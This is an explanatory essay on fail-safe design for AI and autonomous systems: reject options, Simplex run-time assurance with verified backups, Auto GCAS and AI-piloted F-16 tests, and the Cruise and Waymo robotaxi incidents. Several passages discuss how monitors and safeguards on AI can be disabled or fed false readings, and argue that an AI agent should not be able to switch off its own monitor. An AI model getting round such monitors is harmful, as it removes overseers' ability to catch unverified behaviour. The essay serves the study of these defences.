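# Safe modes and tamper protection for AI systems, and when to build them in

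## What it means for an AI system to fail safely

A system fails safely if it does little harm when something goes wrong with it. How to achieve this depends heavily on the machine. When a lift's cable fails, brakes clamp the car to its guide rails, and the passengers are stuck but survive. But an aircraft whose engines stop in mid-air is in serious danger. Engineers worked on this problem for lifts, boilers and trains long before anyone built software that learns from data, and they now face it in robotaxis, chatbots and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). They can use safe modes, which move a system into a restricted or backup condition when nobody can trust its normal operation, and tamper protection, which stops people from removing safeguards or makes the removal visible or useless.

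Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system passively safe if it stays safe while doing nothing, as a lift does but an aircraft doesn't. Software is not always passively safe, even if somebody can switch it off. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) describes a design in which an industrial controller executes a fail-safe command whenever an incoming instruction would break the agreed protocol. The paper lists as a limitation that the design's guarantees hold only if doing nothing is always safe. Some plants may have no fail-safe command to execute, and in others it may be dangerous for the controller to do nothing afterwards.

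### The terms

A *safe state* is a condition a system can enter after a fault in which the remaining risk of harm is acceptably low for that setting. A gas boiler with its valve shut is in a safe state in a house, where losing heat is usually only an inconvenience, but it might not be in a hospital in January. A *safe mode* is a planned operating mode with reduced powers or abilities. In a car's "limp mode", for example, the engine computer caps the power after a sensor fault so that the driver can still reach a garage. The *fallback* is the simpler or weaker component that takes over when the main one is withdrawn, such as a car's thin spare wheel, which is not safe to use at motorway speed.

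The *monitor* is the component that decides when a system should leave normal operation. A very simple one is the cut-out that switches off a kettle that has boiled dry. A monitor can miss a real problem, or it can produce a *false trip*, which is an alarm or a safe mode triggered when nothing is wrong. For example, burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm, and after this happens enough times, people take the battery out.

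Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that has most of these parts. Mines have no GPS, and the drone may lose its signal. If it does, it retraces its path and lands. The loss of signal is the trigger, the return flight is the safe mode, and the landed drone is in the safe state.

The protective check can break too. A *fail-closed* check then blocks everything, and a *fail-open* check lets everything through. In a power cut, the electric lock on a server room stays shut, while the one on a fire exit releases. Neither is right in every case, so anyone who puts a filter in front of a chatbot has to choose what happens when the filter crashes.

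A *fail-operational* system keeps performing an essential function after a fault, because stopping would itself be dangerous. A hospital with a backup generator is an everyday example. NASA requires something similar of crewed spacecraft. If the vehicle loses communication or the crew is incapacitated, it must be able to put itself in a safe condition and maintain the functions that keep the crew alive, without help from the ground. To do this, it needs spare components, preferably of different designs so that one flaw does not disable them all. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes how the protection systems around CERN's Large Hadron Collider combine spare components with stopping. The spare components may keep a protective function available after a part breaks. If protection can no longer be guaranteed, fail-safe logic withdraws the permit that the hazardous operation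 needs to run. Stopping is an easy last resort to choose there because a particle beam can be stopped safely.

### Safety is not reliability

A component is reliable if it nearly always does what its specification requires, whereas safety is about harm. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. By this definition, a system can be safe even if its parts sometimes break.

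A more reliable system is not always a safer one. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a pressurised tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A thinner tank with a relief valve that lets gas out is less reliable but safer. A system can also meet its requirements and still be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and nobody had dealt properly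 with the chance that this sensor would fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment. The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aeroplane. This approach is hard to apply to general-purpose language models, because the developer doesn't know what systems other people will build the model into. Refusing to answer is a good safe state for a homework helper, but it may be a bad one when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

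### Declining to answer

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) considers how four general strategies from safety engineering would apply to a learned model. Designers can exclude the hazard (for example, by not using hydrogen in an airship), add a margin of strength, or surround the system with procedures such as audits and training. The fourth strategy is "safe fail", which means that a system remains safe when it fails in its intended operation. Varshney's examples are electrical fuses, the dead man's switch on a train and the safety valve on a boiler.

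The machine-learning counterpart is the *reject option*, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) report that it cannot give a reliable answer. Typically, a person then looks at the case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the common version, in which the classifier computes a probability πᵢ(x) for each possible label i of an input x and takes the largest as its confidence, r(x) = maxᵢ πᵢ(x). It answers if r(x) is at least a threshold t, and otherwise rejects the input.

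Take an invented classifier that labels 1,000 medical scans as healthy or diseased, and gets 112 wrong if it has to answer every time.

| Threshold | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Referred to a doctor | Referred, though the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 920 | 76 | 8.3% | 80 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 200 | 128 |
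| 0.9 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 | 300 |

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules, uses the standard names for the two quantities being traded off. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *selective risk* is the average loss on those cases. Both fall as the threshold rises, but each further referral removes fewer errors on average. The first 80 referrals in the table remove 36 errors, roughly one for every two scans a doctor has to read. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 28 more errors but adds 200 referrals, about one error for every seven scans. The last column counts the false trips.

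The confidence below which the system should refer a scan to a doctor depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral. If a wrong answer causes a loss C and a referral causes a loss R, then answering a scan with confidence p causes an average loss of (1 − p)C, and referring it is better whenever p < 1 − R/C. The threshold is 0.9 if an error is ten times as bad as a referral, and 0.8 if it is five times as bad. This holds only if the confidence figures are accurate, so that answers at 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and if the doctor makes no mistakes and has time for 400 scans.

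OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model was two percentage points less accurate but made about a third as many errors, which is a large improvement. Still, more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

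### Errors that give no signal

The bottom row of the table still contains 12 wrong answers, all with a confidence of at least 0.9. These matter most here because a monitor needs some sign of trouble to act on. A broken sensor often gives one, such as a signal that goes dead or jumps out of range. But a neural network that misreads a scan returns a label and a confidence score, just as it does when it reads one correctly. The phrase "silent failures", from the title of *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), describes these errors well.

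*Classification with Reject Option* separates two reasons for a classifier to reject an input. The input may be ambiguous, because it falls where the categories overlap, or novel, because there was little or no training data like it. A confidence threshold handles ambiguity fairly well but novelty badly, and Varshney explained why. Classifiers tend to be least confident near the boundary between categories, so distance from the boundary stands in for confidence. But where there were no training examples, the boundary's position reflects only the assumptions built into the learning method, and distance from it means almost nothing. A very strange input can therefore be far from the boundary and get a high score. Varshney's remedy was to send rare combinations of features to a person every time, whatever the score.

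Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess when uncertain because training and testing reward guessing, much as an exam without negative marking does. They want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, since adding a few more tests for false statements would leave the main incentive in place. A common check is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This catches random slips, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it can miss systematic errors that the model repeats each time.

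A model's confidence can still help it decide when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often as its confidence fell. Its default threshold was very low, at about 39%, and above that it usually answered. A poorly set threshold is easier to fix than the lack of any confidence signal.

Engineers usually put the monitor outside the AI component. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes pairing a complex learned component, which nobody can fully verify, with a much simpler monitor and a verified mechanism for reaching the safe state. Aircraft engineers use a similar arrangement, in which a backup controller takes over flying the plane. This works where somebody can write down the rule the monitor enforces, such as a top speed or a minimum distance. ISO/IEC list the lack of a prior specification among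 the problems of verifying AI, and it is a problem for monitors too. For example, nobody has a short formula for whether a paragraph of medical advice is true. Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national safety frameworks in 2024 and found only adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. None of the frameworks mentioned independent guards.

### Tamper protection

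*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), named after the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, describes safety engineering as concerned with failures, design defects, human error and foreseeable misuse, "rather than an intentional, goal-directed and adaptive adversary". Unlike a fault, a person who wants to remove a safeguard will look for its weak spot and try again after the first attempt fails.

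*Tamper protection* means any measure against unauthorised changes to a system or its safeguards. A *tamper-resistant* device is hard to alter, like an electricity meter whose screws turn only one way. A *tamper-evident* device shows that somebody has altered it. The foil seal on a bottle of pills is easy to break, but the next person can see that it is torn. A *tamper-responding* device disables itself, as a card payment terminal does by erasing its secret keys when someone opens the case.

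Safe modes need tamper protection because a safe mode that anyone can switch off protects only against accidents. Factory workers in a hurry have sometimes taped down the switch that stops a press when its guard is open. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* warns that a fail-safe may rely on the integrity of the devices that trigger it. An attacker who can feed the monitor false readings can keep the safe mode from triggering without tampering with the safe mode itself. For AI, protection depends heavily on who runs the system. A company that keeps a model on its own servers also keeps the monitor there. If it releases an *open-weight model*, one whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and change, each user decides whether to run a monitor.

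Tamper protection also needs a safe state. A device that shuts down when someone opens it has entered a safe mode, and a false alarm can trigger the same response. It is tolerable for a payment terminal to erase its cryptographic keys because somebody dropped it, but shutting down a pacemaker would be far worse than the tampering.

### What IEEE 7009-2024 asks of designers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a standard on this subject, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. In its public abstract, IEEE (2024) describes a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, which designers should make "robust, transparent, and accountable". Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous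 and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short guide to the literature behind it. The guide is not an official IEEE position.

The project authorisation for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017) cites concern about systems that keep operating after a malfunction, and calls for clear criteria "to terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations in a safe and consistent manner". Terminating the operation is a safe way for a lift to fail, but it suits an aircraft badly. The authorisation also promises procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The abstract of the finished standard keeps the rest of that scope almost word for word but leaves out the scale. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the working group dropped the idea, since a grade that let a buyer compare two robots would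 be an odd thing to omit.

*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written while the standard was being drafted, names three sources of failure: environmental stress, the system's inadequate models of its environment, and worn components. None of these involves a deliberate attempt to remove a safeguard. IEEE has since authorised a companion project, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, on how to intervene when a system in operation behaves anomalously.

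NIST, the US standards agency, makes a broader recommendation in its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework it is now revising. It says developers should demonstrate that a system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". This is sensible but hard to demonstrate, because a model's confidence is least informative beyond those limits.

### Four questions

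Mechanisms as different as a spare flight controller and a lock inside a chip can be compared on four points: what the safe state is, what triggers the move into it, who can disable the mechanism, and whether designers built it in from the start or added it as a *retrofit*, after they had designed or released the system.

The answers are easy for the lift. The safe state is a car clamped to its rails. A mechanical governor triggers the clamps when the car moves too fast, whatever the cause. Only someone with access to the machinery can disable the governor, and the manufacturer fits it before the lift carries any passengers.

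Safe failure is rarely simple to define for an AI system. A chatbot's safe state might be a refusal, or a weaker model that answers in place of the main one, and the trigger might be a second learned model, which can itself fail without anyone noticing. The people who can disable the mechanism range from a few employees of the developer to anyone with an internet connection. *Safety* takes the usual view that designing safety in is easier than patching it later, but a designer who starts early has to guess which failures will matter.

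## Aircraft flown by AI with a verified backup controller

An aircraft cannot stop in midair when something goes wrong, so its backup controller has to be able to fly it. The backup can still be much simpler than the main controller, because it only has to keep the aircraft clear of the ground and of other aircraft, not win a dogfight or save fuel. Engineers can analyse and test such a simple program thoroughly. They can then let an AI that they cannot analyse fly the aircraft for as long as the backup could still rescue it.

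*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach *run-time assurance* because the safety check happens while the system is operating. Checking a neural network beforehand is much harder. Commercial aviation limits the most dangerous failures to about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights alone cannot show that an AI meets that limit.

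### The Simplex architecture

A common form of run-time assurance is the *Simplex architecture*. It has an advanced controller, which nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The advanced controller is usually a neural network or some other complicated program, but it can also be a human pilot. Many times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

1. The advanced controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as "turn left".
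2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out that command for one time step.
3. If the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from there, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch discards the command and the backup takes over.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace the AI without verifying the safeguard again. This is a big advantage when models change every few months. Hobbs and colleagues warn against treating the safeguard as a substitute for some confidence in the AI itself. The monitor, the backup and the switch also have to work correctly, because there is no further safeguard if they fail.

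### The recoverable set

The switch has to act before the aircraft breaks any safety rule, because acting afterward is usually too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. A state here means the position, the speed and anything else that determines what happens next. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a precise definition. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when a controller applies command a in state s, and β(s) for the command that the backup would choose in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe states and satisfies this condition:

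if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

If the aircraft starts in the recoverable set R, the backup controller β keeps it there. The monitor accepts the AI's command a if the predicted next state f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise the system applies β(s). Either way, the next state is in R. Repeating this argument at every step shows that an aircraft that starts in R stays there, however bad the AI's commands are. This conclusion depends on f accurately predicting how the real aircraft moves.

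The recoverable set also depends on the backup controller. A drone whose backup can only brake has a smaller set than one whose backup can also climb over obstacles.

If a drone flies straight at a wall at 20 m/s and its backup brakes at 5 m/s², its braking distance is v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If checking and reacting takes 0.2 seconds, the drone covers another 20 × 0.2 = 4 m, so the backup must take over when the wall is still 44 m away. At 43 m, braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the drone still looks fine. Doubling the speed to 40 m/s increases the required distance to 168 m.

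The 44 m figure is based on the drone holding its speed during the 0.2 seconds. If the AI is accelerating towards the wall at 5 m/s², the drone reaches 21 m/s before the brakes come on, and it needs about 48 m. If the brakes are weaker than expected and slow the drone at only 4 m/s², a drone that switches to the backup at 44 m hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Engineers add a margin for errors like these, but a larger margin causes more false trips. If the backup took over at 60 m, it would sometimes brake when the AI was about to turn away in time.

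### Auto GCAS

The best evidence that this approach works comes from a system in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the US Air Force's research laboratory. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur in crashes where the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

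Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the cockpit warning to pull up, or to the instructor shouting the same over the radio from another aircraft. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

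The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a buffer, and starts the recovery when the two meet. This checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the recoverable set, without requiring the whole set to be mapped in advance. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one computed afresh each time, and pilots know this one from their training. The safe state is flight clear of the terrain, and the pilot regains control once the aircraft reaches it.

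The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This makes it fail-open, meaning that a fault leaves the pilot flying without protection. Staying active could be worse, because with a broken navigation unit the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

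The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. A setting for low flying uses smaller buffers, which give less protection but cause fewer interruptions. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system.

False trips were a serious worry. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would tolerate, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to define a nuisance recovery as one that begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. At 400 knots an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time, so there is little room between annoying the pilot and acting too late.

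NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives the latest figures, from a conference speech by Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and Israel will now fit it to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin sells the system, and its figures don't include false trips. But a rescue like the one in Arizona is much easier to believe than most claims about accidents avoided, because the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft recorded what happened.

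### Why a retrofit was possible

The F-16 first flew in 1974, and the US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS forty years later. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes it as part of an update to the aircraft's flight software. The F-16 already measured its own position and velocity, and on newer versions digital computers already moved the control surfaces. Auto GCAS depended on these digital controls, which engineers had built in for other reasons, to fly the recovery. Asia Times reported that older F-16s with analogue flight controls went without the system for years longer.

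Separating the safeguard from the main controller also helped, because nobody had to redesign the controller. The recovery manoeuvre was already standard, and the hazard was well understood.

Even so, the retrofit was slow. Lockheed Martin says nearly three decades of research went into the system. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleets, the research laboratory finished its tests in 2010, after 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Installation began four years later, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months. The delay left pilots exposed to their leading cause of death, although some of that time went into making false trips rare enough for pilots to leave the system on.

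According to Aviation Week, the US Navy is only now about to start fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### AI agents in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests AI pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes its first AI flights in 2022 and 2023. In less than a year, the school and DARPA, the US military's research agency, went from installing AI agents on the aircraft to flying them in mock dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and nose-to-nose attacks later, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

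Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI through a control independent of it, and they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. An AI that needed a pilot to take over on one flight in ten would still have about an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover.

A safety pilot serves as both monitor and backup, and has very little time to act. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in just over a second, which is hardly enough time for a person to recognize a mistake and steer away. Automatic limits would have to act earlier, for example by preventing the AI from pointing the aircraft at another one within a certain distance.

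The Air Force is now testing such limits along with more capable agents. In April 2026, an AI agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The agent found its target with live infrared data, whereas earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor readings. In a parallel test called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the school put another developer's agent on the aircraft to evaluate updated safety constraints, meant to keep an AI within limits the operator sets.

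In Simplex terms, such a limit is a rule for the monitor. It still needs a backup that can fly the aircraft when the AI reaches the limit, and in the 2022–2023 dogfights that backup was a person. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that Air Force flight tests of other AI-capable F-16s also had a human "on the loop", meaning someone who can step in but doesn't approve each action.

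A human pilot can turn off Auto GCAS, and the designers had good reasons for allowing this. An AI agent that replaces the pilot should not be able to turn off its own monitor, which is there because nobody has verified the agent.

### Giving control back to the AI

In the original Simplex design, once the backup takes over, it stays in control permanently. This is safe, but it ends the mission. The drone in the earlier example would brake in front of the wall and hover there until somebody retrieved it.

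If the backup returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the AI may head for the wall again, so the backup brakes again and control switches back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and note that it can wear out the machinery and make the ride unpleasant. Auto GCAS avoids it by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Phan and colleagues propose two rules for switching back to a neural controller. Under the first, the system simulates the AI for a number of steps and returns control only if the monitor would not have to intervene during that time. The second, simpler rule is to wait until the vehicle is a set distance from the point where the monitor would intervene. A badly chosen rule wastes time but cannot cause a crash, because the monitor still checks every command after the AI resumes control.

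The interruption is also used to retrain the AI. While the backup is in control, the AI keeps proposing commands, which the aircraft doesn't execute. A simulation calculates where each command would have led, and the training penalises those that would have taken the aircraft outside the recoverable set.

How a neural network is trained strongly affects whether it proposes unrecoverable commands. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the backup's safe command replaced any unrecoverable command the network proposed, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network was penalised for its own unrecoverable command. The researchers then tested the networks from 1,000 random starting positions. Those that had learned from replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while the penalised ones never did.

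A likely explanation is that training never exposed the networks in the first group to the consequences of their own mistakes. This is a toy problem, and the result may not carry over to a fighter jet. Still, building in a backup from the first day of training carries a risk, because the AI may come to depend on it unless the training treats every rescue as a failure.

### Checking an unverified backup

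Simplex needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance, and for some tasks nobody knows how to build one. Steering fifteen aircraft out of each other's way, for example, is much harder than pulling one aircraft up. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) therefore verify the backup's plans during the flight instead of verifying the backup itself in advance.

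At each step, the AI proposes its next command, and the backup proposes a complete plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere the vehicle can safely remain. A car might pull over and stop, and a group of aeroplanes might fly in circles that don't cross. A checking program simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the system stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system continues the last plan that passed.

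Suppose the drone from the earlier example is 43 m from the wall, its reaction time is negligible, and the system checks a plan every 0.1 seconds. The AI proposes to continue at 20 m/s, so the backup plans to fly on for one step, which takes 2 m, and then brake, which takes 40 m. The plan passes because it needs only 42 m. One step later, the drone is 41 m from the wall and the AI again proposes to continue. The new plan also needs 42 m, so it fails. The drone follows the rest of the old plan, braking at once, and stops 1 m short of the wall.

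Mehmood and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe even if both the AI and the backup are faulty. The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a correct checking program and an accurate model of how the vehicle moves. In their simulation of a group of F-16s, neural networks flying without the checks caused a collision. With the checks, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like pattern, staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

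The proof doesn't guarantee that the vehicle reaches its destination. A checking program that rejects every new plan is still safe, because the vehicle then follows its first plan forever.

### Counting fallbacks

A low collision rate can come from a good AI or from a backup that constantly interrupts a bad one. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose that developers report how often a robot uses its fallback alongside how often it collides. In their design, when no proposed action passes the fixed safety rules, the robot stops, then tries backing up to an earlier position, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person for help. Developers would also report how often the robot reaches each of these stages.

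This is a good proposal for safety as well as usefulness. Suppose a backup fails once in every 1,000 times it takes over. If it has to take over on one flight in 1,000, its failures cause one crash in a million flights. If it has to take over on one flight in five, they cause one crash in 5,000. A few hundred test flights would distinguish the two AIs by how often the backup takes over, long before either was likely to crash.

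Zhong and colleagues also tested a learned model that predicts the risk of each action. In simulated robot tasks, adding it to the fixed safety rules raised the success rate by 7 percentage points. The model still missed 14% of collisions, so it seems wise that it can choose only among actions that have already passed the fixed rules.

### Measurable danger and predictable motion

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do the job, since the extra parts add cost, can fail themselves and give an attacker more targets. Where a complex controller is necessary, the danger must be measurable, for example as height above the ground or distance to another aircraft. The aircraft's motion must also be predictable enough for the monitor to detect the danger while the backup can still act.

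Physics can predict how an aircraft will move, but the measurements used in those predictions can be wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose AI models, but warns that errors can enter wherever a neural network interprets the sensors. For example, if the network misjudges where a wall is, a monitor that relies on the same network will calculate the braking distance correctly but measure it from the wrong place. The paper recommends that such networks report "unknown" when conditions fall outside their designers' assumptions, so that the monitor can act cautiously when information is missing.

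Both requirements are much harder to meet for software that produces text. A language model can also hand over to a weaker fallback model, but engineers have no known way to calculate in advance when it would be too late to switch, as they can with the 44 metres.

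## Robotaxis that stop when they are unsure

Unlike an aircraft, a robotaxi can usually stop when something goes wrong, so its designers don't have to make it fail-operational or write a backup program that can finish the trip. If the car is unsure what to do, it can stand still while a person in a control centre looks through its cameras. In three incidents, though, the planned response itself did harm. One car dragged an injured pedestrian along the street while pulling over. In the other two, so many cars stopped at once that they blocked the roads.

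### The minimal risk condition

The industry calls a robotaxi's safe state the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, an engineering society, defines the levels of driving automation in *J3016* (2021), which describes this state as a "stable, stopped condition". The driver or the automated system brings the vehicle to this state to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Robotaxis are meant to be Level 4 vehicles, which must be able to reach it without human help. They need to do so when a part fails or when they leave the conditions they were designed for, such as a mapped city centre or dry weather.

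Engineers call the movement that gets the car there the *minimal risk manoeuvre*. Its form depends heavily on the setting, according to the entry *Minimal risk manoeuvre* in Connected Automated Driving's European glossary, so a car on a motorway may need a very different manoeuvre from a slow shuttle in a town. Under J3016, designers may have the car stop in its lane, leave the traffic before stopping, or drive itself back to the depot.

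Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" only has to be a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. Despite the name, it doesn't have to carry the lowest possible risk. A car stopped in a motorway lane at night could meet the definition if the alternative was to drive on with broken sensors.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wants J3016 to set a minimum standard. His proposal, published by Stanford CIS (2022), separates two meanings of "minimal risk condition". The *attainable* condition is the best that the automated system can achieve in its present state. The *expected* condition is what a vehicle ought to achieve on a given road, regardless of how good its software is. If a car stops in its lane because its software can't detect an empty hard shoulder, it has reached the attainable condition but not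 the expected one. Smith would call this a failure, although it counts as a success under the current definition.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

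Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned, which includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent of why the car moved again. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe the impact was and which side of the car was hit, then chose a response based on both. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop in this case. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves out of traffic before stopping.

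To work out where the car had been hit, the software checked where the sensors had last detected the object. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Even the milder response should have left the car where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software calculated that it still had to move over.

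Exponent found no broken part and no software fault that could have contributed. The software carried out a planned safety manoeuvre in a situation where that manoeuvre was dangerous. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without looking.

A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre. Cruise ranked faults in its cars on a five-level scale. At the first two levels a car could keep driving, at the third it pulled over, at the fourth it slowed to a stop while avoiding places such as junctions, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. These graded safe modes are sensible, but the scale covers only the condition of the car. The software had lost track of the woman, but as the car dragged her, it registered a fault because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and it stopped the car. Koopman notes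 that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, thinks the car should have waited for a person. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, so pausing for a few seconds would have given somebody the chance to keep it still.

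Koopman suspects that public pressure influenced the design. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that in the months before August 2023, San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases of self-driving cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic. Complaints like these give a company a good reason to make its cars clear the road quickly. Koopman's explanation is plausible, but the published investigation doesn't establish it.

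California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and eventually stopped operating.

### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then cross in turn. In some cases the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for a reply before moving.

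J3016 calls this *remote assistance*. The worker gives advice and the car does all the driving. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote worker sees that it is an empty bag. Answering takes little time, so a small staff can look after many cars as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

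Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Requests rose far above the usual volume at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

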